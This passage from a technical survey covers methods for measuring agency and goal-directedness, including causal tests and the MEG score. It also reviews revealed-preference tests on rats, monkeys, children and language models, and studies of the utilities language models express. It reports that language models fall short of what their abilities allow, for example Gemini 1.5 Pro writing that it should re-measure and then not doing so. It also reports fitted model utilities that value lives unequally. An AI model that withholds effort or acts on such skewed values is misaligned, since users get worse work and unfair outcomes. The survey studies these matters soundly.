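The system does the same thing in both cases, but the probability of agency differs by a factor of almost 300 because in one case a goal on the modeller's list happens to lie in the direction of travel. The length of the list also matters. With 20 goals instead of four, and moves that suit only one of them, the probability of agency would drop to about 0.48.

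### Balloons and walls

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent description had four possible goals, one per balloon. The device description let the next move depend on the last move and on what was directly ahead, which allows about $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. The researchers steered the triangle along various paths and calculated the probability of each path under each description. The scores below are the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, so lower is better, and a lead of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

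| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Taking 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Changing balloons on the way, with a fixed goal assumed | 64.49 | 92.14 |
| Changing balloons on the way, with switches allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 |
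| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The straight path favours the agent description by odds of more than 900 to 1. Even the very indirect route to the blue balloon favours it, because the balloon would be hard to reach by accident. The path that turns from one balloon to another looks like a device's if the modeller assumes one lasting goal, but overwhelmingly like an agent's if the modeller allows occasional switches. Orseau and colleagues set the chance of a switch at step $t$ to $1/(t+1)$, so frequent switches still count against the agent description.

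The wall-follower is less convincing as evidence. Orseau and colleagues argue that a simple reactive rule explains its behavior better than a desire to avoid walls does, but they did not test that desire, because avoiding walls was not among the four goals. A high probability for one description also only means that the other was worse. The random path gets a 92% probability of being a device, yet giving every move a probability of 1/4 would have scored 138.6, which beats both descriptions.

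A more general list of devices would solve part of the problem but create another. If the list contains every computable rule, weighted by the length of its program, it also contains programs that take a goal and work out how to pursue it. The device description's predictions can then fall behind the agent description's by no more than a fixed amount that depends on the length of such a program, however long the observation lasts. Orseau and colleagues suggest weighting programs by running time as well, which loosens this limit. The lasting advantage of talking about goals therefore seems to depend on the observer having limited computing power, unlike Dennett's Martian, who could predict the system by tracking its particles.

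### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents* that a method that looks only at what systems actually do may mistake a rock for an agent if the rock is just the right size to block the water in a pipe. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm would set a different price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to prices, but the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

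Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

If an experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times in four, choosing right succeeds only 30% of the time, and the mouse should switch to left. It should also switch if the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left. The experimenter has to keep the change in place for many trials so that the mouse can learn about it, then compare the mouse's settled behaviour with its behaviour before the change. The experimenter would learn nothing from a secret change in a single trial, because even a perfect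 agent could not respond to it.

Kenton and colleagues change one mechanism at a time, holding the rest fixed, to find out which variables matter to the system. They then cut causal links to discover why the system responds. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse has no reason to care how slippery the floor is, because its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. They also check that a response disappears when the system's choice has no effects, since a response that remains cannot be for the sake of those effects. Their algorithms use these results to draw a diagram showing which variables are decisions and which are goals.

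Checking whether a system adapts to how it influences people can reveal influence that a quick analysis misses. Earlier researchers had proposed that a content recommender should aim for the clicks predicted from a model of a user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. But suppose engineers fit the model to past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would the recommender's policy. The system would then be adapting to how it influences people, which Kenton and colleagues count as a sign of goal-directed influence.

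The proof that the algorithms draw the right diagram depends on two strong assumptions. Every agent must maximise expected utility in every situation, including after every experimental change, and the experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way. Experiments on real rats meet neither condition. Under weaker assumptions, the algorithms still find decisions but may also mislabel other things as decisions.

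Under this definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone swapped the heater for a cooler. It would keep running the cooler and make the room colder and colder. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) the same way, because the training process adapts but the finished policy usually does not.

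This test helps with prediction because it shows when a goal will transfer to new conditions. "It wants to block the water" predicts the rock's behaviour perfectly until someone changes the pipe. A goal that still predicts behaviour after such changes can also predict it in conditions that nobody has observed.

### How much does a goal help?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimising that function.

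Getting predictions from a utility function requires an assumption about competence. MacDermott and colleagues take every average utility $u$ that a policy could achieve and, for each, find the policy that achieves it while being otherwise as random as possible. This gives a set of model policies $\Pi_U$, from hopeless to perfect. In standard sequential problems they are close relatives of the Boltzmann planner, with different values of $\beta$. The score of an actual policy $\pi$ is

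$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid s_D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

where $D$ runs over the system's decisions, $s_D$ is what it observes before each one and $n_D$ is the number of options. The score is the improvement in predictive accuracy over a random guess.

Suppose a mouse that can see the cheese goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model policy also goes towards it with probability 0.8, and the average logarithm of its predicted probabilities is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$. The average for a coin toss is $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

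Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and a system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect. Less intuitively, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such systems a negative score instead. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions and options, so the maximum for ten two-way choices is 6.9. Anyone comparing a mouse with a firm would have to correct for this.

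When the goal is unknown, the researchers search for the utility function with the highest score. They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent towards a cliff. A policy that moved at random about a tenth of the time ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) scored 2.4 for the true reward function and 26.1 for the best function the search found. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9. Less competent policies look less goal-directed, as they should, but the gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is large. A likely reason is that the model policies rarely make mistakes that lose much reward, whereas these policies were as likely to move at random beside the cliff as anywhere else. If so, the assumed form of the errors affects the score as well as the inferred goal.

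In another experiment, the researchers used optimal policies and enlarged the target from one square to four. As the target grew, the score for the true reward function went from 37.8 to 21.4, 16.8 and then 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues describe this as a decrease, although the last step is a small rise, and explain that reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The search for an unknown goal scored between 32.1 and 35.4 throughout, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares, and a goal containing only those squares predicted its path better than the full target did. For the single-square target, the search scored lower than the true reward function. The researchers warn that the search may miss the best candidate, so its result is only a lower bound.

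MEG measures prediction only in the situations that a system currently meets, a weakness that the causal test was designed to avoid. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the world. MacDermott and colleagues suggest also calculating the score after experimental changes, but leave this for later work.

### Do language models use the abilities they have?

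A language model outputs text, and the trick reward function $R_\pi$ would give any deterministic model the maximum MEG score for producing exactly the text it produces, so an informative test needs a goal outside the text.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic goals in a simulated world of blocks. They also wanted to separate effort from ability, since a model that builds a bad tower may be doing its best. Their score is

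$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of abilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

Suppose two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model estimated heights as well as it can, it should manage 17 cm, but it builds a tower of 16.6 cm. It gains 1.6 cm over the random average out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is $1.6/2 = 0.8$. A weaker model that can manage at most 16 cm could score 1 by building a 16 cm tower, which is shorter than the first model's.

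The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. Models could measure as often as they liked. In one task, they had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. In another, they knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers that were as equal as possible. In a third, they had to build those towers while the program replaced 20% of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of these elements. The researchers ran each model 30 times per task with three, four and five blocks, tested the component skills separately, and used 10,000 simulations to estimate how well the models would do if they fully used those skills.

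Most models fell short of the level their abilities allowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their small shortfalls might have been due to chance. The most common failure was measuring too little. Every model measured each block fewer times when finding the height was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

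The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order in a test of whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell down. This suggests that goal-directedness may be a fairly stable trait, so that measuring it on one task gives some information about others. But a similar ranking is not enough to predict a model's score on a new task, and all the tasks used blocks. Everitt and colleagues would like hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. They ran the tests in March and April 2025, and none of these models is among the strongest now.

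The word "goal" is also ambiguous here. The researchers measured pursuit of the goal in the prompt, but developers also train models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures once may be pursuing those goals very well. In that case, the score would show that the stated goal is an incomplete guide to the model's behaviour, but not that the model lacks goals.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a test closer to Kenton and colleagues' idea. The researchers changed an agent's environment in controlled ways and gave it tasks with several goals. The agent coped well with changes that left the difficulty the same and with goals that were only steps towards something else, but harder tasks and irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected it. A model of this agent would therefore have to include its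 distractibility as well as its assigned goal. The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read information from a network's internal activity, to look for goal-related information before and after the agent reasoned.

### Does the answer depend on who measures?

Each method begins with choices that only the modeller can make.

| Method | What the modeller supplies |
|---|---|
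| Orseau and colleagues' comparison | Candidate goals, candidate device rules and a model of the environment |
| Kenton and colleagues' causal test | Variables, and interventions that the system can learn about |
| MEG | Decision variables, the variables that goals may concern, and an environment in which to run other policies |
| Everitt and colleagues' score | A stated goal and a way to divide the task into separate skills |

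Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. We could say that a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Another is that real agents respond to each other. If two mice compete for the cheese and one walks away, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Modelling what each mouse thinks about the other soon requires too much computation to be practical.

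The problem of detail is less serious for prediction than for philosophy. The goals "this cheese" and "any cheese" predict the same behaviour when there is only one piece, and an experimenter can tell them apart by replacing that piece with another. Competition between agents is a bigger obstacle in practice because MEG, as defined, treats everything outside the system as a fixed environment, and few animals or firms have one.

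Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to identify goals from a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to identify a network's task from its weights. The probes did no better than chance. The researchers infer that a network can realise the same goal in too many different ways for the probes to detect it. This is weak evidence about agents, because the networks only classified points and did not pursue goals, and the probes were given raw weights rather than activity during a task.

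Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a more general argument. They start from four common requirements for agency, taken largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that checking each one requires a choice that the system itself does not settle:

- *A boundary.* Someone holding a stick may be one agent with the stick or without it.
- *Being the source of its actions.* Kenton and colleagues' procedure can find an agent with one set of causal variables and none with another.
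- *A goal.* Some goal fits any behaviour, so the observer needs a principle for dismissing trivial ones.
- *Adaptation.* A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, which one observer may call adapting and another may call following the same rule throughout.

Abel and colleagues call a full set of these choices a reference frame and conclude that every measurement of agency is relative to one. Their argument is philosophical so far, with no mathematical definition of a frame and no proof.

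Even so, the conclusion is plausible, and Kenton and colleagues' work contains a good example. In one type of reinforcement learning, a "critic" estimates the reward of each action and an "actor" uses those estimates to choose actions. The causal test identifies two agents with different goals when the diagram includes all the variables, but only one agent, which pursues reward, when it includes fewer. Kenton and colleagues accept both diagrams as accurate.

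A generic model can still apply even if agency depends on a frame of reference. Speed depends on one too, and the same laws of motion apply to trains and planets. The two descriptions of the actor and critic differ on how many agents there are, but both can be right about which action comes next. Anyone who reports that a system is 82% likely to be an agent should also report the list of goals and devices used, so that others can repeat the calculation.

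But stating the frame is not quite enough, because students of agency have no agreed rule for choosing one and nothing like the physicist's rules for converting a speed from one frame to another. If a modeller picks the goals for the rat, the variables for the firm and the boundary for the language model separately, each time after seeing what works, then most of the predictive success may come from those choices. The model as a whole would then be agent-specific, even though its equations were shared. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power could serve as the rule for choosing frames. For this to support a generic model, the modeller would have to choose the frame on one set of behaviour and test it on another, using the same procedure for every kind of system. The demonstrations so far fall well short of that. Orseau and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues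 used small grids, and Kenton and colleagues worked through hypothetical examples.

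## Do animals, people and language models choose as if they maximised a utility?

Since the 1970s, economists have tested whether animals and people choose as if they maximised a utility. Their method, revealed preference, doesn't require a list of candidate goals. The economist offers a subject the same goods at different prices and checks whether its purchases contradict each other. The only assumption about the subject's goal is that it could always get something slightly better, which for food or money usually means that more is better. Without that assumption, no purchases could fail the test, because a constant utility function fits any purchases, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*.

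### Two purchases that contradict each other

Suppose a subject has 10 tokens to spend on apples and grapes each day. On Monday an apple costs 1 token and a grape costs 2, and the subject buys 2 apples and 4 grapes, written (2, 4). On Tuesday an apple costs 2 and a grape costs 1, and the subject buys (4, 2). Both purchases use all 10 tokens.

At Monday's prices, (4, 2) would have cost 8 tokens. The subject could have bought it and had 2 tokens left for more fruit, so Monday's purchase reveals a strict preference for (2, 4). But at Tuesday's prices, (2, 4) would have cost 8 tokens, so Tuesday's purchase reveals the opposite preference. No fixed ranking in which more fruit is better can produce both purchases.

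The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this to chains. If a subject buys A when it could have afforded B, and buys B when it could have afforded C, it must not buy C when A would have cost less. Any utility maximiser obeys this rule. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that whenever a set of purchases obeys GARP, some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains all of them. So the utility model implies nothing about such data beyond GARP.

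The proof turns on finding two numbers for each purchase $t$: a utility level $u_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$, which acts as the value of one more token. With $p_t$ for the prices and $x_t$ for the bundle, they must satisfy

$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t) \quad \text{for every pair of purchases } s, t$$

For the purchases above, this requires $u_2 \le u_1 - 2\lambda_1$ and $u_1 \le u_2 - 2\lambda_2$. Each utility would have to be lower than the other, so there is no solution.

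Now suppose the subject buys (4, 3) on Monday and (3, 4) on Tuesday instead. Each bundle would have cost 11 on the other day, which was too much, so there is no contradiction. Setting both utility levels to 0 and both values of $\lambda$ to 1 works, and for $a$ apples and $g$ grapes it gives

$$U(a, g) = \min(a + 2g,\; 2a + g) - 10$$

Both purchases have a utility of 0, and nothing else that the subject could afford on either day scores higher.

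The test can also predict new purchases. On Wednesday each fruit costs 1 token and the subject has 7 tokens, exactly enough for either earlier bundle. A consistent subject who spends everything must buy between 3 and 4 apples. If it bought 2 apples and 5 grapes, for example, it would be choosing a bundle it passed over on Tuesday, when it could have bought that bundle for 9 tokens. The earlier purchases do not determine the exact choice within this range, because many utility functions fit them.

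Most real subjects contradict themselves at least once if they make enough choices, so economists also measure how severe the contradictions are, usually with the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). To calculate it, the economist multiplies every budget by a fraction $e$ when working out what the subject could have afforded, and finds the largest $e$ at which the contradictions disappear. In the first example, each rejected bundle cost 8 out of 10 tokens, so the contradiction disappears when $e$ falls to 0.8, which is the CCEI. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) interprets this as a subject wasting up to 20% of its budget through inconsistent choices.

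### How often would random choice pass?

A subject can pass without having any preferences. To check for this, the economist Stephen Bronars proposed simulating subjects who choose at random from the same budgets and counting how many pass.

With the Monday and Tuesday budgets, a contradiction requires the subject to buy fewer than $3\tfrac{1}{3}$ apples on Monday and fewer than $3\tfrac{1}{3}$ grapes on Tuesday. If every affordable number from 0 to 10 is equally likely, each event has probability 1/3 and both happen with probability 1/9, so a random chooser would pass 89% of the time. We would therefore learn almost nothing about a subject from a pass, although a failure would still refute a fixed ranking.

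Larger price changes and more budgets make the test harder to pass by luck. Harbaugh, Krause and Berry note in *GARP for Kids* that market prices move so little that studies of household spending have little power to reject rational choice. An experimenter, by contrast, can change prices as much as the test requires.

### Rats, pigeons and monkeys

John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and colleagues gave rats and pigeons budgets by using levers that delivered food. The number of presses allowed was the animal's income, and the amount of food per press set the price. According to a summary by Harbaugh and colleagues, each animal kept the same budget for about two weeks, by which time its consumption had settled. The experimenters then changed the relative prices and adjusted the income so that the animal could still get exactly what it had been eating.

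For example, a rat with 12 presses might take 6 portions each of foods A and B, at one press per portion. Each portion of A then starts to take two presses, and the rat gets 18 presses, enough for its old diet. If it now takes 7 portions of A and 4 of B, its choices are inconsistent, because it could have had that diet for 11 presses before the change. A rat with consistent choices never takes more of A after such a change. In the experiments, 87% of the rats and 81% of the pigeons took less of the food that had become harder to get.

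These figures are less impressive than they look. In the example, a rat that chose anywhere from 0 to 9 portions of A at random would avoid the contradiction two times out of three. The CCEI doesn't solve this problem either, because, as Andrews (2026) warns in *Revealed Rationality*, it can equal 1 despite a violation when a rejected bundle costs exactly the whole budget, as it does in this kind of experiment.

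A rat could also pass every GARP test without comparing the foods at all. If it pressed the two levers equally often whatever they delivered, it would press each one 9 times after the price change and get 4.5 portions of A, fewer than before. This habit always passes because splitting the presses equally maximises a simple utility function, the product of the two food quantities.

Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos trained three capuchin monkeys to trade tokens with people for slices of apple and for a sweeter food, either gelatin cubes or grapes. The two foods cost the same at first, and then apple cost half as much as the other food. Allen, Dziewulski and Rehbeck (2021), in *Making sense of monkey business*, reanalysed the data and found that whether the monkeys maximised utility depends on how maximising utility is defined.

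*Deterministic* utility maximisation requires every choice to fit one fixed ranking. A monkey that bought 8 slices and 4 cubes when prices were equal, and 4 slices and 7 cubes when apple was cheap, would fail this test, because each time it could have afforded the other purchase. Two of the three monkeys failed.

*Average* rationality applies the same rule only to mean purchases, as if each monkey had a favourite mixture and varied around it. All three monkeys passed. The monkey AG bought an average of 6.08 apple slices and 5.92 other pieces at equal prices, then 9 slices and 4.5 other pieces when apple was cheap. These averages do not contradict each other, because the second combination has 13.5 pieces and AG could have bought only 12 with the first budget.

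*Random utility* maximisation allows the ranking of options to differ on each occasion, but requires every choice to be the best one under that occasion's ranking. For AG, the main requirement is that purchases of more than six of the sweeter pieces do not become more common when apple gets cheaper. All three monkeys passed this test too, and the data could not distinguish random utility maximisation from average rationality.

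Allen and colleagues point out that experiments on people usually record one choice per budget and apply the deterministic test, while the animal experiments starting with Kagel's usually apply the average test. So a finding that rats and people both "maximise utility" may describe two different properties. Allen and colleagues also warn that the capuchin experiment may have had little power to detect violations. The averages for one of the three monkeys, AG, are almost exactly what it would get by spending half its tokens on each food whatever the prices. The other two monkeys shifted their spending towards apple when it became cheaper, which an equal split cannot explain.

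Capuchins depart from the model in other tasks. *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects* lists experiments, many of them with token markets, in which capuchins showed loss aversion and the endowment effect, which is a tendency to value a thing more after coming to own it. A fixed ranking of goods can't account for the endowment effect, because the ranking stays the same whether or not the animal owns them.

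Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017), in *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility compatible with basic principles*, gathered far more data per animal from two rhesus monkeys. On each trial a monkey touched one of two pictures, each representing a bundle of two drinks in set quantities. The experimenters kept one bundle the same, added a little of one drink to the other bundle and varied that bundle's second drink until the monkey chose each bundle half the time. They repeated this to find 660 such points and joined them into indifference curves, which connect bundles that the animal values equally.

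The curves on any one map never crossed, as a stable ranking requires. One monkey gave up about twice as much blackcurrant juice for a unit of grape juice, about the same amount for strawberry juice, and less for water. When both parts of the bundle were blackcurrant juice, it traded them roughly one for one, which suggests it understood the pictures. Curves fitted to the existing points also predicted new points. The monkeys' preferences were transitive and remained consistent when the number of options changed.

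In this experiment, "preference" means choosing one bundle more often than another, not every time. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues say they tested a version of the theory in which choices are partly random. Their monkeys' choices therefore support a weaker claim than the one that failed for two of the three capuchins. But their results are easier to use for prediction than the capuchin results, because they include measured exchange rates between drinks.

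### Children and adults

Harbaugh and colleagues gave children and undergraduates 11 lists of between three and seven bundles of crisps and fruit juice. The participants circled their favourite on each list and had two chances to change their minds. The experimenters then picked one list and handed over the bundle the participant had circled on it, so any choice could determine what the participant received. For comparison, the researchers simulated 10,000 random choosers who picked each bundle as often as the real participants did.

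| Group | Participants | Average number of choices in violation | Share with no violations | Average CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 7 years old | 31 | 4.3 | 26% | 0.93 |
| About 11 years old | 42 | 2.1 | 62% | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates | 55 | 2.0 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Random choosers | Simulated | 8.3 | 2% | 0.75 |

Only 2% of the random choosers passed, so the 11-year-olds' results are evidence of consistency. The youngest group's CCEI of 0.93 is less impressive than it sounds, because random choice scores 0.75 on these lists. The same score could mean something else on a different set of budgets, so comparing a child's CCEI with a monkey's is informative only if both faced similar budgets.

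Consistency seems to develop between ages 7 and 11 and then level off, at least on this test. Among the 11-year-olds, it was not significantly related to mathematical ability. The researchers caution that people who pass might fail a harder test.

The researchers first tried economics graduate students and faculty as the adult comparison group, but these participants recognised the test and cared more about avoiding embarrassing violations than about getting the snacks they liked. Most took as much as possible of a single good, which they knew would satisfy GARP. Their choices were consistent but did not reflect their tastes well.

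Adults' results vary greatly with the task. Harbaugh and colleagues report that James Andreoni and John Miller asked 142 students to divide money between themselves and someone else under eight budgets, and only 9% violated GARP. Reinhard Sippel had 42 students choose among eight goods under ten budgets, and 24 of them violated GARP. In an earlier experiment, Battalio and colleagues changed the prices in a psychiatric hospital's shop. Between 5% and 50% of the patients made inconsistent choices, depending on how the researchers allowed for recording errors. A pass rate therefore applies only to the subjects, goods and budgets tested, and is not a general measure of human rationality.

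### Language models with a budget

The first well-known GARP test of a language model, by Yiting Chen and colleagues in 2023, is now mainly of historical interest. They gave GPT-3.5 budgets for decisions about risk, time, sharing and food. Andrews reports that the model's average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four domains, higher than people's in comparable experiments.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated two of these tasks on four later models and varied how they asked the questions. In the risk task, the model divided 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates and was told that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. In the sharing task, it divided the points between itself and another player. The researchers asked the questions one at a time, then all in one prompt, then as multiple choice.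 Each condition had 100 runs of 25 budgets. Each cell below gives the average CCEI for risk and then for sharing.

| Model | One question at a time | All 25 in one prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 / 0.994 | 0.999 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 / 0.999 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 / 0.968 | 0.841 / 0.756 | 0.853 / 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 / 0.994 | 0.739 / 0.889 | 0.902 / 0.916 |

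Average human scores on comparable tasks range from 0.881 to 0.980 for risk and from 0.860 to 0.967 for sharing. The two large models score above these ranges in every format. The small models do so only sometimes, and they can fall well below the ranges when the format changes but the budgets stay the same. In the standard format, all four models scored significantly higher than simulated random choosers, so luck does not explain their high scores there.

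Results also depend on the model's version. Multiple choice made GPT-3.5 less consistent, but not GPT-4o. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so we can infer little about current systems from their scores, except that this test may be too easy for them. Andrews notes that the original tests used only two goods and fairly few budgets, and suggests richer tests, since asking a language model thousands of questions costs little.

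Findings about personas conflict. Wang and colleagues told the models to act as people of various ages, sexes, ethnicities and occupations, and found no effect on the CCEI. But Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Wen in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" made models substantially less consistent.

GARP tests usually keep the wording fixed while the prices change, so a model can pass even if its preferences change with the wording. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem in which individual and group interests conflict. The models chose the second option 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other. This was not a GARP test, but no utility function over the outcomes alone could produce that difference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) similarly finds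 that models choosing portfolios were coherent about economic content such as risk and return, but still responded to features that should have been irrelevant.

Passing GARP in a risk task also does not show that an agent maximises expected utility. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) found that language models widely violated the axioms behind expected utility, though they did substantially better when they used more computation to reason before answering.

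### Preferences about the state of the world

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, went beyond money and points. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, to estimate how often a model would choose $x$ over $y$. Then they fitted a utility with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ to each event:

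$$\Pr(\text{chooses } x) = \Phi\big(d / s\big), \qquad d = \mu_x - \mu_y, \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$$

Here $\Phi$ converts a difference in utility into a probability. If $x$ has a mean utility 1 higher than $y$ and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time. This is a random utility model, like the one that fit the capuchins' choices, so it allows for some inconsistency.

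The fit was better for larger language models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. Simple probes could predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity, and did so better in larger models. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

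The most widely discussed results were exchange rates. The researchers fitted the curve $U(N) = a \ln N + b$ to each kind of good, where $N$ is the quantity, and calculated what quantities of different goods had equal utility. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. These ratios are very sensitive to small errors in the fitted values. If $a = 1$ for both countries, a difference of 2.3 in $b$ gives a ratio of 10 to 1, but half that difference gives only about 3 to 1.

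A critic who reran the published code showed that the wording of the question affects the ratio. The original question asked which of two groups the model would prefer to see saved, without saying what would happen to the other group. In the critic's run, GPT-4o treated 1 Japanese life as worth about 6.2 American lives. After the critic added that the people in the other group would die, the figure fell to about 1.7. The order of the countries stayed the same, but most of the difference between them disappeared.

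The paper's first author replied that the original question deliberately asked the model to compare two pieces of news, not to choose whom to save. The new wording, the author said, described different states of the world. This reply is a fair defence of the fitted utilities, but it undermines the conclusion that GPT-4o would trade lives at those rates. The author also accepted that the models have no single utility function, and said that the exchange rates were much closer to one to one when the models could reason before answering.

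The critic also objected that stating a preference is not the same as acting on it. The author answered that, for a language model, writing is effectively acting. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether stated preferences carry over to other work. They reproduced the coherent utilities and then gave models realistic tasks that they could do well or badly. Direct encouragement changed the quality of the work, so the models could vary their effort. The researchers then promised outcomes that the models had ranked highly in return for good work. They concluded that coherent choices between pairs of outcomes are no evidence that those outcomes act as incentives or affect behaviour elsewhere. Judged by whether they carry over to other tasks, the fitted utilities describe how a model answers one type of question.

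### One test, many utility functions

Researchers can test whether rats, children and language models satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), and many of them do much better than chance. This is a success for a generic model, because nothing in GARP is specific to a species or a machine. But the model only implies that a subject's choices will be consistent with one another. To predict what the subject will buy, an economist also needs to know its tastes, and must infer them from that subject's own choices.

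The prediction for Wednesday depends on what the subject bought on Monday and Tuesday. The subject who bought (4, 3) and (3, 4) must buy between 3 and 4 apples. Another subject, with the same money and prices, might buy (8, 1) on Monday and (5, 0) on Tuesday. These purchases also obey GARP, but any Wednesday purchase of more than 3 apples would be consistent with them, including 7 apples and no grapes. An economist who knew only that both subjects had passed could not predict which of them would buy more grapes.

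Wang and colleagues found the same separation within individual language models. Personas did not significantly change any of the CCEI scores, but they changed 36% of the results in a set of economic games. Models with near-perfect scores also made very different choices from each other. In one game, for example, DeepSeek-V3 took more risk than people did, and GPT-4o took less. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* also finds that preferences vary enough between models to change which investments they would pick.

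Requiring consistency can still be useful when there is little data about a subject. Andrews reports that Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) further trained a general forecasting model on artificial purchases that obeyed GARP, after which it predicted real consumers' choices substantially better. The artificial purchases didn't reflect any particular person's tastes, so the improvement suggests that the shared part of the utility model has some predictive value of its own.

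Language models' preferences may also be more alike than those of animals or people. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, even across model families, so a utility function fitted to one large model might be a reasonable first guess for another. They suspect that this is because the models' training data overlap. If so, the guess would depend on that shared data and would not help predict a pigeon's choices.

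## Do departures from utility maximisation follow common rules?

GARP and the CCEI measure how badly a subject's choices contradict each other, but not in what direction. A rat that errs at random can get the same score as one that always errs the same way. A generic model can account for random errors with just a noise term, but errors peculiar to one species require a model of that species. If pigeons, people and slime moulds all depart from the utility model in similar ways, though, one model might describe the departures too.

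### Matching

The oldest candidate for a common rule comes from three hungry pigeons. In 1961 Herrnstein, in *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response*, let each bird peck at two keys. Food became available on each key at irregular intervals, for example every 2.25 minutes on average on one and every 4.5 minutes on the other. After many sessions, each bird's share of pecks on a key was within about 8 percentage points of the share of food it got there. With $B$ for pecks and $R$ for food deliveries, this is the *matching law*:

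$$\frac{B_1}{B_1 + B_2} = \frac{R_1}{R_1 + R_2}$$

A bird that gets 60 deliveries from the left key and 30 from the right should make two thirds of its pecks on the left.

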